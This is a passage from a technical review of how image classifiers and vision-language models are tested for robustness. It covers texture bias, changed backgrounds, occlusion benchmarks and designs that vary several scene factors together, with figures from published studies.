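*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the general conclusion that others have drawn from such conflicts. A conflict between two cues shows which one the model follows, but not how well it would manage with the other alone. A model might recognise a grey mug easily and still label a striped one "zebra", because stripes are such strong evidence for zebras. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much worse people and networks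 performed. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, though newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers relied on it much less. Medical-imaging models relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

Conflict tests still find a bias towards texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) put one category's texture on another category's shape in small photographs. Standard models mostly followed the texture, while models trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. This can be consistent with Burgert and colleagues' finding, because they measured which cues a model needs, while the conflict test measured which cue it follows when the two disagree. A renderer makes it easy to run both tests on the same object, such as a mug rendered first in plain grey and then in zebra stripes.

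### Clutter, context and coffee

Leclerc and colleagues also tested the ResNet-18 on different backgrounds, but these results are harder to interpret. They first placed 16 objects in 20 HDRI environments, with random poses and sizes. Average accuracy was five times higher in a factory yard than on a grey pier. The background affected accuracy much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

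In the larger test, with 408 environments, the mug was hardest to recognize indoors and in cities, probably because those backgrounds were more cluttered. The team measured clutter by running an edge-detection filter over each background and averaging the brightness of the result.

Even if clutter explains the low accuracy indoors, the model may still have used context. Objects that usually appear with mugs may have helped it in the kitchen, but by less than the many edges there hurt it. To find out, the tester would have to compare the kitchen with an equally cluttered place where mugs are rare, such as a workshop. The light also changed with every environment, so part of the advantage of skies and fields may have come from daylight. The accuracy results show that some environments are more difficult, but they don't identify a shortcut.

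The wrong labels suggest one, though. Against a sidewalk, the model's second most frequent answer was "traffic light", and against a pond it was "birdhouse", although neither object was in the scene. Traffic lights are plausible beside a sidewalk, so the model may have based its label on the background. The tester could check by running the model on the same backgrounds without the mug.

The experiment with water, milk and coffee in the mug gives clearer evidence of a shortcut, because only the liquid changed. Among viewpoints from which the inside of the mug is visible, 20.7% kept the same label across all mixtures. That figure depends on how many mixtures were tried, because each new one is another chance for the label to change. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence, since the label "coffee mug" was more likely when the mug held coffee.

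### Photographs with new backgrounds

Photographs can provide a direct comparison for background tests, because a researcher can cut out the object and paste it onto another background. This leaves the light on the object unchanged, as does rendering with a transparent film in Blender.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds using ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad categories such as dog, bird and vehicle. They pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same category, and onto one from a randomly chosen category. Five models trained on ImageNet scored 6 to 14 points lower with the random backgrounds than with the same-category ones.

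The same-category version is an important control because comparing the random backgrounds with the original photographs would have greatly overstated the role of context. The five models scored 91–97% on the original photographs but only 70–85% when the object had a new background of the same category. Cutting out and moving the object therefore lowered scores by 11 to 21 points, even though the background category stayed the same.

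Xiao and colleagues also trained models on backgrounds alone. These models reached 40–50% accuracy, against 11% for random guessing, so backgrounds contain information about the label. The team searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made a model give the background's category. A misleading background therefore exists for most objects, but such backgrounds may be uncommon. Training on randomly paired objects and backgrounds raised accuracy on such pairs by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs.

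The object's size makes a large difference. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) shrank objects from ImageNet photographs and placed them on their own background or a random one, after software had filled in the hole left by the original object. The table gives accuracy with the object in the centre of a 224 × 224 pixel image. The ViT-Base was trained first on images with text, as CLIP is, and then on ImageNet.

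| Object size | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | ViT-Base, own background | ViT-Base, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 44.8% | 7.2% |
| 84 × 84 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 63.7% | 28.6% |
| 112 × 112 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71.3% | 46.4% |

At the largest size, changing the background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 19 points. At the smallest, it lowered accuracy by 30 points, to less than a quarter of its original value. Renders can show a similar dependence on object size. Leclerc and colleagues found a mountain scene in which a model failed to recognize an orange only at certain sizes. The table's figures probably exaggerate the role of context, however, because Fatima and colleagues moved the whole rectangle around each object. This put a patch of the old surroundings on the random background, where its edges would have been more visible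 than on the original background.

All of these tests use backgrounds that either match the object or don't. In November 2026, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, published a test with degrees of mismatch. They pasted objects cut from ImageNet photographs onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object, and ranked each pairing by how different the two objects' categories were. The distance between categories i and j is

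d(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the list of weights that a classifier's last layer uses to score category i. The cosine is close to 1 when two categories depend on similar features. Bersch and colleagues combined the distances from ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale.

Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant for all 35 models tested, including CLIP. Six models shown backgrounds without an object still gave the correct label 13.3% of the time on average. Removing the natural background behind an object lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points.

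On a minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than nature scenes, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the scene. Distances between object and scene based on features from several separately trained vision models gave the same overall decline, but distances based on WordNet or on CLIP's text features gave differently shaped curves. The test therefore measures mismatch as image classifiers represent it, which may differ from what people would find out of place.

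Bersch and colleagues also examined why one model, ViT-B/16, failed. This model divides an image into patches, and the team could read off which category each patch supported. In some failures, many patches supported the correct object but the final answer was wrong, because the model had detected the object and then given too much weight to the background. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images the team had analysed. As the mismatch grew, though, most of the additional failures were ones in which few patches supported the object.

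## Adding objects that hide part of the target

Unlike a new background, an occluder hides part of the target and so removes some of the information about it. Even an ideal model will fail once enough of the target is hidden, so the tester needs to know how much of it the occluder hides, and which part.

### Measuring the hidden share

A renderer gives the amount exactly. The tester renders the target alone and counts the pixels it covers, A, then adds the occluder without moving the camera and counts the pixels where the target is still visible, V. The hidden share is

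h = 1 − V/A

If a mug covers 8,000 pixels when rendered alone and 5,200 when rendered behind a cereal box, 35% of it is hidden. Both counts should come from masks, which record the object visible at each pixel and which Blender can save alongside the image. Comparing the colours of the two renders would not work, because the box may cast a shadow on a part of the mug that is still in view. Masks are also quick to render, so the tester can slide the box sideways and recount until the hidden share reaches a chosen value, such as 30%.

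*RelaxFlow* (2026) applies the same measure to rendered rooms, comparing each piece of furniture's full outline with its visible part. People struggled to tell what kind of object it was once 80% or more was hidden, so a model's wrong answer in that range is weak evidence of a fault.

### Which part goes missing

Suppose a mug covers 10,000 pixels and its handle takes up 1,500 of them. A card that exactly covers the handle hides 15% of the mug and leaves a plain cylinder, which could be a cup or a pencil pot. A card of the same size in front of the mug's smooth side also hides 15%, but it removes almost nothing that helps identify the mug, because the rim, base and handle remain in view.

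Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, used a vision model's attention to estimate where in an image the information about an object lies. They note that half of it may be in 10% of the pixels.

The heatmaps by Leclerc and colleagues suggest which parts might be decisive, but only by comparing different viewpoints. With an occluder, the tester can keep the pose and the hidden share fixed, move the card to many positions, and calculate for each point s on the surface

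D(s) = accuracy when s is visible − accuracy when s is hidden

A large value marks a part the model relies on. A negative value means that hiding the part helps, which is plausible for the interior of Leclerc and colleagues' mug. An occluder usually hides neighbouring points together, so the method finds regions rather than exact points.

### Patches, pasted objects and 3D occluders

The simplest occluder is a blank patch, made by setting some of the pixels to a single colour. Its straight, sharp edges can look like part of the object's outline, and it's often unclear whether the patch covers the object or is a hole in it. According to *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, people are much better at recognising an object when something covers parts of it than when the same parts are deleted. The paper's explanation is that a missing handle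 is evidence that an object isn't a mug, unless something could be hiding the handle.

Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, using ThreeDWorld renders of one object hiding another. People named the hidden object correctly in 76.5% of trials when they had just seen the occluder alone, and in 72.5% when they had just seen a different object. A plain patch offers little of this help, and Kang and colleagues warn that geometric masks may pose a different task from real occlusion.

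The colour of the patch also affects accuracy. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, laid identical stripes over 80 ImageNet photographs in black, in a colour from the object, or in a colour from the surrounding scene. People judged whether two pictures showed the same kind of object, and were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes and 85.5% with scene-coloured stripes. Older convolutional networks, by contrast, did worst with black stripes. Two of the three transformers were more like people, though the differences were small, and the third, Swin, resembled the older networks. A test that uses only black patches may therefore exaggerate the weakness of older networks.

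An occluder cut out of another image and pasted in has a natural texture, but its lighting comes from a different scene, it casts no shadow on the target, and it may have a visible edge. For *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had an image generator produce occluders and GPT-4o choose the most plausible of ten positions for each. After two rounds of checking by hand, they kept 1,365 of 40,000 images. They rejected some for reasons other than poor compositing, such as a target that was too well hidden, but good composites are still hard to produce automatically.

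A pasted object may also have a label of its own. If a model answers "dog" for a mug behind a dog, it may have recognised both objects when it could give only one answer. The tester can remove "dog" from the permitted answers, or add a control image with the dog beside the mug. The dog hides none of the mug in the control, so any drop in accuracy there comes from the dog's presence.

A 3D occluder is part of the scene, so the renderer gives it the right perspective, light and shadows. The model may still label the occluder instead of the target, and the occluder's shadow changes the light on the visible part of the target. Rendering the scene again without that shadow separates the two effects.

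### Patch removal and NVD's reply

In the best-known comparison of networks under occlusion, Naseer and colleagues (2021) divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into a 14 × 14 grid and blacked out randomly chosen patches. With half the patches black, the convolutional network ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, scored 70%. A larger version, DeiT-B, scored 37% with 90% of the patches black.

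These figures measure how much of the photograph is missing, not how much of the object. The design also suits DeiT, which divides an image into 16 × 16 pixel patches. The removed patches match this grid exactly, so every remaining patch is intact. ResNet-50's filters, by contrast, run across the borders of the removed patches and pick up edges that were not in the original photograph.

To test whether the gap came from convolution itself or from the age of the convolutional networks, Ruiz and colleagues repeated the test with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The four older ones in the 2021 study had lost half their accuracy with about 10% of the patches missing and nearly all of it by about 40%. ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy even with more than half the patches missing. Swin was only slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt up to that point, but much more accurate beyond it. Convolution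 therefore does not make a collapse inevitable. ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in both design and training, so the result doesn't show which of the two explains its higher accuracy.

They then tested whether patch removal resembles real occlusion, using the occlusion part of their rendered dataset, NVD. One of three occluders (a stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block) slides from left to right between the camera and the target. None of the three has an ImageNet label, so a model is less likely to name the occluder instead of the target, though each could still resemble an object that has a label. Unlike scattered patches, each occluder hides one connected region, sits at a definite depth and receives the same light as the target. The L-shaped block also leaves different parts of the target visible than the solid die does.

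Each network's share of correct answers kept fell steeply as the occluder approached the centre. At the centre, Swin kept a larger share than ConvNeXt in all five matched pairs. With the occluder further to the side, the two were close, with Swin often slightly ahead. This agrees with the patch test, in which Swin's lead was also largest under severe occlusion.

However, Ruiz and colleagues plotted their results against the occluder's position, not h, the share of the target that is hidden. A die at the centre may hide most of a computer mouse but only a small part of a microwave, and the curves average over both. Measuring h for every render would show whether Swin does better when more of the target is hidden, or only with certain objects.

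### Vehicles behind pasted objects

Standard networks did badly in early tests of occlusion. Chandler and Mingolla (2016), in *Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition with Deep Neural Networks*, found that an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy fell quickly to chance as more of the object was hidden. They built their own dataset because heavy occlusion is rare in collections such as ImageNet, since people tend to photograph objects in clear view. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, reported that AlexNet matched people on unobstructed objects but did significantly worse on occluded ones, while a network with feedback connections matched people on both. Kang and colleagues (2026) trained 23 network designs on occluded images and found that a deep network without feedback did nearly as well as the best network with it, which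 weakens the case for feedback.

*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) used 500 photographs of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, each with two to four pasted occluders. In 77% of the photographs, the occluders hid 60–80% of the vehicle. The models trained only on unobstructed vehicles, because no training set could cover every way a vehicle can be hidden.

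Occluded PASCAL3D+ adds occluders to photographs labelled with each object's pose. It has three levels, with 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80% of the object hidden. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) used it to test methods for estimating an object's orientation. The paper's own method was best at the lightest level and within 0.5 points of the best at the middle one, but fell behind at the heaviest. The competing methods were trained on different data and some used larger images, so the scores may differ for reasons other than robustness to occlusion.

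Compositional networks came out of work on occluded vehicles. They cluster the features that a convolutional network finds, then assign the features at each image location to either an object category or an occluder. A wheel hidden by a bush therefore need not count as evidence against the object being a car. Earlier studies found that this design outperformed ordinary convolutional networks under occlusion, but those studies used few categories and compared it mainly with old networks.

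### Real occlusion, and how people compare

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, tested these claims on real occlusion. Their benchmark, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), has about 88,000 images in 23 categories, cropped from video frames of partly hidden objects such as parrots, cats and zebras. Researchers can't remove whatever blocks the object in a real image to count the hidden pixels, so the benchmark has only three levels of occlusion: nothing hidden, up to half hidden, and more than half hidden. The team trained every model further on unoccluded images only.

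Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a subset of 552, using menus that narrowed from broad groups to a category. The table gives accuracy on that subset, excluding the two people who did worst. Mixup and CutMix are training methods that combine pairs of images.

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
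| DeiT with CutMix | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

People also lost almost 15 points, so much of the models' loss was probably unavoidable. Swin's deficit of 2.8 points at the heaviest level of occlusion is too small to mean much, because each level has only 184 images and Swin's score has a standard error of about 3 points. The team had removed small and blurred images, choosing the cut-off so that the top models scored about 90% when nothing was hidden.

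On the full test set, CompositionalNet came last at every occlusion level, possibly because IRUO's scenes and categories are much more varied than those in the vehicle tests. All 14 combinations of model and training method lost between 29 and 35 points from the lightest level to the heaviest, so the models that did best under occlusion were mostly the ones that did best without it.

Fence-like occluders were a clearer weakness. Kassaw and colleagues covered unoccluded images with solid grey boxes, grids or slanted lines. At high levels of occlusion, Swin was close to people with solid boxes, but grids and lines widened the gap by about 9 points at the highest level. In a second test, squares of up to 4 pixels hurt Swin more, relative to people, than larger ones did. Swin processes images in patches of 4 × 4 pixels. Larger squares can cover some patches completely and leave others clear,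 while small squares hide part of nearly every patch. Only five people took part in each test, so the gap sizes are rough estimates.

Scattering may also explain much of ResNet-50's drop to 0.1% accuracy in 2021, when Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of the patches. The model still scored 54% on Kassaw and colleagues' images when black boxes hid more than half of the object. Choosing among 23 categories, as it did there, is easier than choosing among 1,000, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

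### Do synthetic occluders rank models correctly?

Kassaw and colleagues also ranked the 14 combinations on real occlusion and on five synthetic kinds. A statistical test showed that the six rankings were far more alike than chance would produce, and they concluded that synthetic occluders are a reasonable substitute for comparing models. But the test only rules out random rankings and doesn't show how well each synthetic ranking matches the real one. The table uses their published ranks to compare each synthetic ranking with the real one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

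| Ranking on | Correlation, up to half hidden | Correlation, more than half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| White boxes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Boxes of random noise | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Pasted objects | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Zebra-print boxes | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| The same images with no occluder | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The last row undermines the case for using synthetic occluders as a substitute for real ones. Accuracy on unoccluded images predicts how models rank under real occlusion about as well as the best synthetic occluder does, and usually better. The agreement between synthetic and real rankings may show only that strong classifiers tend to beat weak ones on any set of images. Pasted objects look more natural than black boxes, but their results matched those under real occlusion less closely.

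When models are similarly accurate, the type of occluder can change which one scores higher. With more than half of the object hidden, DeiT scored higher than Swin when the occluders were pasted objects (73.1% to 69.8%), but lower when they were real (57.4% to 59.4%). A plain Vision Transformer (ViT) came last of the 14 models on all five kinds of synthetic occlusion at both levels, but 8th and 11th on real occlusion. DeiT has nearly the same architecture and did well on the synthetic images, so this ViT's poor synthetic results are more likely due to its training than its design.

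The size of an accuracy drop transfers from artificial to real occlusion even less well than a model ranking does. Black boxes covering up to half of the object lowered Swin's accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.2%, but its accuracy was 75.1% under real occlusion at the same level. Some of that difference probably has other causes, because the images with real occlusion show different moments and may also be blurrier or more crowded. Kassaw and colleagues did not test rendered 3D occluders, so NVD's finding that Swin handles occlusion better than ConvNeXt still needs to be checked separately against photographs.

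### Reasoning about what is hidden

Vision-language models can answer questions about the hidden part itself. Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, showed them objects in a regular pattern, such as bread rolls in rows, with a black box over some of them. The model had to give the total as if the pattern continued behind the box. There are 924 photographs and 1,250 simple drawings of dots or squares, each with and without the box. For a true count y and an answer ŷ, the error is

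100 × |y − ŷ| / (y + ŷ)

An answer of 16 when there are 20 rolls gives an error of 11.1%.

On the photographs, the average error of four models from 2024 rose from 21.1% without the box to 27.4% with it. GPT-4o's rose only from 13.3% to 14.8%. Most of the error therefore occurred even when every object was in view, and testing only the occluded photographs would have led to wrongly attributing it to the box. On the drawings, GPT-4o's error rose from 5.9% to 9.7%. People had errors of 3.8% and 0.9% on samples of the occluded photographs and drawings, respectively.

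Liu and colleagues' benchmark, O-Bench, contains 4,588 questions about their 1,365 composites. Some are about whether an object is partly hidden, and others are about what the whole object looks like or what percentage of it is out of sight. The best of 22 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 62.2% across the five tasks, compared with 89.6% for three volunteers and 35% for guessing. Many models were near chance at saying whether an object was partly hidden, and most tended to overlook occlusion rather than report it where there was none. When the models had to pick the right description of the complete object, average accuracy fell from 57.3% with less than 20% hidden to 36.8% with 40% or more hidden. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their overall scores by about 5 points.

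These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores describe only that generation. Pothiraj and colleagues note that vision-language models were already accurate at naming partly hidden objects, so the scores don't show that the models couldn't do this.

For a robot, hiding the destination can be as damaging as hiding the object to be moved. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) adds objects that block the robot's view during simulated tasks, at several levels of severity. When the object to be handled was hidden, most existing policies did much worse under heavy occlusion than under light. When the destination was hidden, the performance of several policies collapsed. The paper's own policy, trained to predict the scene from another viewpoint, held up better at nearly every level.

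## Varying several factors together

A model may recognise a mug that is far away and a mug on a crowded desk, yet fail when the mug is far away on a crowded desk. A one-factor-at-a-time test never includes that last scene. Suppose a classifier's accuracy on a set of mugs is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain background | Cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 95% | 90% |
| Far | 90% | 40% |

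Distance alone costs 5 points and clutter alone costs 5 points, so the separate effects predict 85% for the far, cluttered mug. The actual figure is 40%. An interaction is a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects, and here it is

40 − 85 = −45 points

A one-factor-at-a-time test would have reported two nearly harmless factors.

Whether two factors interact can depend on the measure. Suppose a mug has a decision margin of 3 in the reference scene, and distance and clutter each lower it by 2. The margin is then 1 with either change alone and −1 with both. The effects on the margin add exactly, but the label is wrong only when both changes are present. An interaction in accuracy may therefore mean only that two moderate losses together push the margin below zero. The error is just as bad for the user, but a tester looking for the cause should check the margins before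 assuming that one factor makes the other more harmful.

Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to find a failure that depended on both object size and environment. They rendered an orange at different sizes in different HDRI environments and averaged a ResNet-18's accuracy over random poses. The model was generally very accurate at 2x zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain environment called "kiara late-afternoon". Testing zoom only in a different environment would have missed this. The result comes from one 3D orange and an old classifier, and it doesn't show whether the background or the light combined with size to cause the failure.

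A low score when several factors change together does not by itself show that the factors interact. For the bachelor's thesis *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, Gutbier (2025) rendered 28 objects in every combination of eight backgrounds, six materials, four light colours, eight camera positions, and fog on or off. The best of eight classifiers, ConvNeXt-Large, correctly classified 37.5% of the 86,016 renders. It correctly classified 70.5% of the 224 renders that showed the object from the front, in its own material, under white light and without fog.

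The thesis calls the severity of combined changes multiplicative but doesn't compute any interactions, though its averages allow a rough check. ConvNeXt-Large scored 61% on front views, 49% with the original materials, 40% under white light and about 36% without fog, each averaged over all the other settings. These scores differ from the overall 37.5% by +23.5, +11.5, +2.5 and −1.5 points. Adding those differences to 37.5% gives 73.5%, close to the 70.5% observed in scenes with all four settings. Addition therefore accounts for most of the gap between these easy scenes and the average one, although there may still be large interactions among other combinations of settings.

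The effect of fog may depend on the background. Fog raised ConvNeXt-Large's accuracy from about 36% to about 40%, and Gutbier suggests that it hides background clutter. If so, fog should help in the city scenes and do little in the desert. This could be checked with the existing renders.

### Following the same scene through each change

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, reports that three combinations of changes cut success rates to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although the models had performed reasonably well under each change alone. The paper cautions that a combined score below the worst single score does not prove an interaction. If each of three changes makes a policy fail on a different 30% of tasks, its success rate under all three will be 10% even if the changes don't interact.

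Following individual cases shows how the effect of combined changes differs from the effect of each change alone. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, ran simulated robots from 400 fixed combinations of task and starting state. They changed the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of its movements and the wording of the instruction, first one at a time and then all at once with the same values. They counted emergent failures, where the robot succeeded under each change alone but failed under the combination, and compensated successes, where it failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under the combination.

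For the policy OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.5% of cases were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. The two almost cancel, so the success rate under the combination was only 0.25 points above the share of cases that passed every single-factor test, even though more than a quarter of cases changed outcome.

Some policies choose their actions partly at random, so they may fail the combined run through bad luck. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole evaluation for three such policies, and the rates of both outcomes changed by less than 3 points. This does not rule out luck, because random failures would occur at a similar rate in both evaluations. Checking whether the same cases failed again would be more informative. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three, so its figures are less open to this doubt.

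To test two changes, the tester renders each scene four ways: the reference version, each change alone, and both together. The comparison is easier because an ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes a similar procedure for testing what vision models represent about viewing direction. The researchers kept the cameras and object positions fixed while they varied the light, the object colours or the floor, and then varied all of these together, along with the shapes.

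### A billion scenes per object

Two factors with two levels each need four renders, but nine factors with ten levels each need a billion. At one second per image, a single graphics processor would take almost 32 years to render them all for one object. Varying one factor at a time would need only 82 scenes, which are the reference scene plus nine new values for each of the nine factors.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument against such tests. Picture the ranges of three factors as the sides of a cube, with the reference scene at the centre. Changing one factor moves the scene straight towards the middle of a face, never towards a corner. All the test scenes therefore lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball takes up 52% of the cube, but with more factors its share shrinks quickly. For d factors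 it is

share = π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For nine factors, the share is 0.64%. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, give the figure for ten, 0.25%, and point out that the test scenes don't even fill the ball, since they all lie on a cross inside it.

The 0.64% is not the chance of finding a failure. If the effects of the factors add up, the scenes on the cross are enough to predict accuracy in every corner. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models proven to be linear, but image classifiers are not linear, so their argument applies. It may understate the problem, because an easy reference scene is often at one end of several ranges, with the object close up and nothing in front of it. The hardest combination is then at the opposite corner,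 twice as far away as from the centre.

One-factor-at-a-time tests remain popular because their results are easy to interpret. If only the lamp moved, then moving it caused any change in the model's output. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which proposes combined tests for robots, recommends keeping single-factor tests to identify sensitivities and to decide how strong each change should be.

### What each sampling design can miss

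The table compares the main options for nine factors at ten levels. Latin hypercube sampling, Sobol indices and worst-case search can also use continuous ranges.

| Design | Scenes per object | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 82 | all interactions |
| Pairwise covering array | 100 to 121 | failures that need three or more factors |
| All single and double changes from the reference | 2,998 | failures that need three or more changes |
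| Latin hypercube sample | any number; 5,000 in *MAPS* | failures confined to a small region |
| Sobol indices | about 11,000, from 1,000 base scenes | rare failures |
| Full grid | 1,000,000,000 | failures between the ten levels |
| Worst-case search | depends on the method | other failures, and how common failures are |

A full grid is practical for two factors. Galella and colleagues rendered a strawberry at every combination of 100 background hues and 100 camera azimuths, for 10,000 images, and mapped each model's confidence across the grid. With more factors, a full grid usually requires fewer levels per factor or fewer objects. Gutbier could render every combination only by using seven categories with four objects each.

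A covering array is a short list of scenes in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2, the list includes every pairing of a distance with a background, a background with a light level, and so on. It must have at least 100 scenes, because any two factors have 100 pairings, and a standard construction needs 121. But most pairings appear only once or twice, with the other seven factors at arbitrary values, so one failure doesn't identify the pair responsible. The 121 scenes also include at most 12% of the 1,000 combinations for any three factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) therefore combines covering arrays for discrete factors, such as car colour, with a search for failures over continuous ones.

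Evidence on how well these lists find failures comes from edited photographs. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four vision-language models on 1,500 questions about photographs. They corrupted each photograph in 20 ways (five kinds, such as blur, at four strengths), altered the text of each question in 20 ways, and tested all 400 combinations. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly under every change applied alone, and Qwen3-VL answered 658. The models got 28.7% and 25.8% of these questions wrong, respectively, under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the answers under combined changes were wrong.

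Wan and Wang then compared methods for choosing 25 combinations to try on each question. The table shows the share of the vulnerable questions each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed most | 80% | 80% |

Testing only the strongest changes can still miss failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% and 11.4% failed under some other combination. This is partly because each strength is a separate random edit, so a heavier set of typing errors may leave intact a word that a lighter set garbled. Camera distance has no such randomness, but the hardest distance can still be in the middle of the range if the model handles objects badly at a particular size in the image. For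 renders, it is probably sensible to start with the combinations that earlier models failed.

Latin hypercube sampling divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are scenes and uses every slice exactly once, in shuffled order. This covers each individual factor very evenly, but not combinations of factors. If a model fails only when four factors are each in a particular tenth of their range, one scene in 10,000 is affected, and a sample of 5,000 scenes has about a 61% chance of missing the failure.

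Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in a result is due to each factor and each interaction. The first-order index of factor i is

Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

To calculate it, the tester averages the result y at each value of xᵢ, takes the variance of those averages, and divides it by the total variance. If the four scenes in the mug example are equally common, distance accounts for 37.5% of the variance in accuracy, clutter for 37.5% and their interaction for 25%. The total index of distance, which includes its interactions, is 62.5%.

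These shares of the variance depend on how common each scene is, so a rare but severe failure adds little to them. Ratto and Saltelli, in *An Efficient Approach to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality*, also assume that the factors are uncorrelated when they split the variance this way. An HDRI environment breaks that assumption if the tester treats light and background as separate factors.

Worst-case search, like any design that combines changes, may produce scenes in which nobody could recognise the object. Gutbier left out oranges because some changes of material or light made them unrecognisable. The tester should check that people can recognise a dark, distant and half-hidden mug before counting a failure on it against the model.

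### What the MAPS analysis found

Galella and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling to measure how much each of their nine factors matters. They chose 100 ImageNet categories from 20 groups, such as furniture and musical instruments, and rendered 5,000 scenes of each 3D object with all nine factors varying at once. They ran 20 classifiers on these renders, all released by 2022 and trained only on ImageNet-1k, and recorded the decision margin m for each render.

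For every pairing of a classifier with an object, they fitted two regressions:

linear: m ≈ Σ βᵢxᵢ

quadratic: m ≈ Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ γᵢxᵢ² + Σ δᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here the xᵢ are the rescaled factor values. Angles that cover a full circle enter as a sine and a cosine. The γ terms allow curved effects, such as a margin that peaks in the middle of a range, and the δ terms allow interactions between pairs of factors.

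Camera distance had the largest average coefficient in the linear regression, and margins shrank as the camera moved away. Camera roll, background saturation and camera elevation also had considerable effects, while the power, elevation and azimuth of the light mattered less. In the quadratic regression, margins fell steeply at very high and very low camera elevations. Camera distance and elevation were among the top three factors for all 20 models. Recent convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt had overall patterns of sensitivity closer to those of transformers than to those of older convolutional networks.

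Lam and colleagues also found that camera angle strongly affected the models that score rendered 3D rooms. Moving the camera from directly overhead to eye level changed CLIP models' scores by 21% to 39% and BLIP-2's by 168%.

The size of the interactions in *MAPS* is harder to judge. The paper presents the interaction scores and the explained variance only in charts. Galella and colleagues calculate a factor's interaction score by adding up the absolute values of all the δ coefficients that involve it. Chance makes every estimated coefficient differ slightly from zero, and absolute values can't cancel out, so a score above zero is not evidence of an interaction. Camera distance, for example, appears in 12 products, because the four circular factors each contribute a sine and a cosine. With 5,000 scenes, the absolute values of those 12 coefficients would add up to roughly 0.1 even if distance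 interacted with nothing.

The explained variance is a better guide. Galella and colleagues fitted each regression on nine-tenths of the scenes and measured how much of the variance it explained in the remaining tenth. The increase in explained variance from the linear to the quadratic regression shows how much the curved effects and pairwise interactions contribute together. A third regression with squared terms but no products would separate the two contributions.

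The variance that neither regression explains comes almost entirely from behaviour of the vision model that is too complicated for a quadratic formula, such as sudden jumps or interactions of three or more factors. This is because the nine factors fully determine the image of a given object, apart from a little rendering noise, and the image determines the margin.

### Photographers' habits or too few pixels?

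Galella and colleagues attribute the effects of distance and elevation to the training photographs, which presumably include few objects seen from far away or from extreme angles. A simpler explanation for the distance effect is that distant objects cover fewer pixels.

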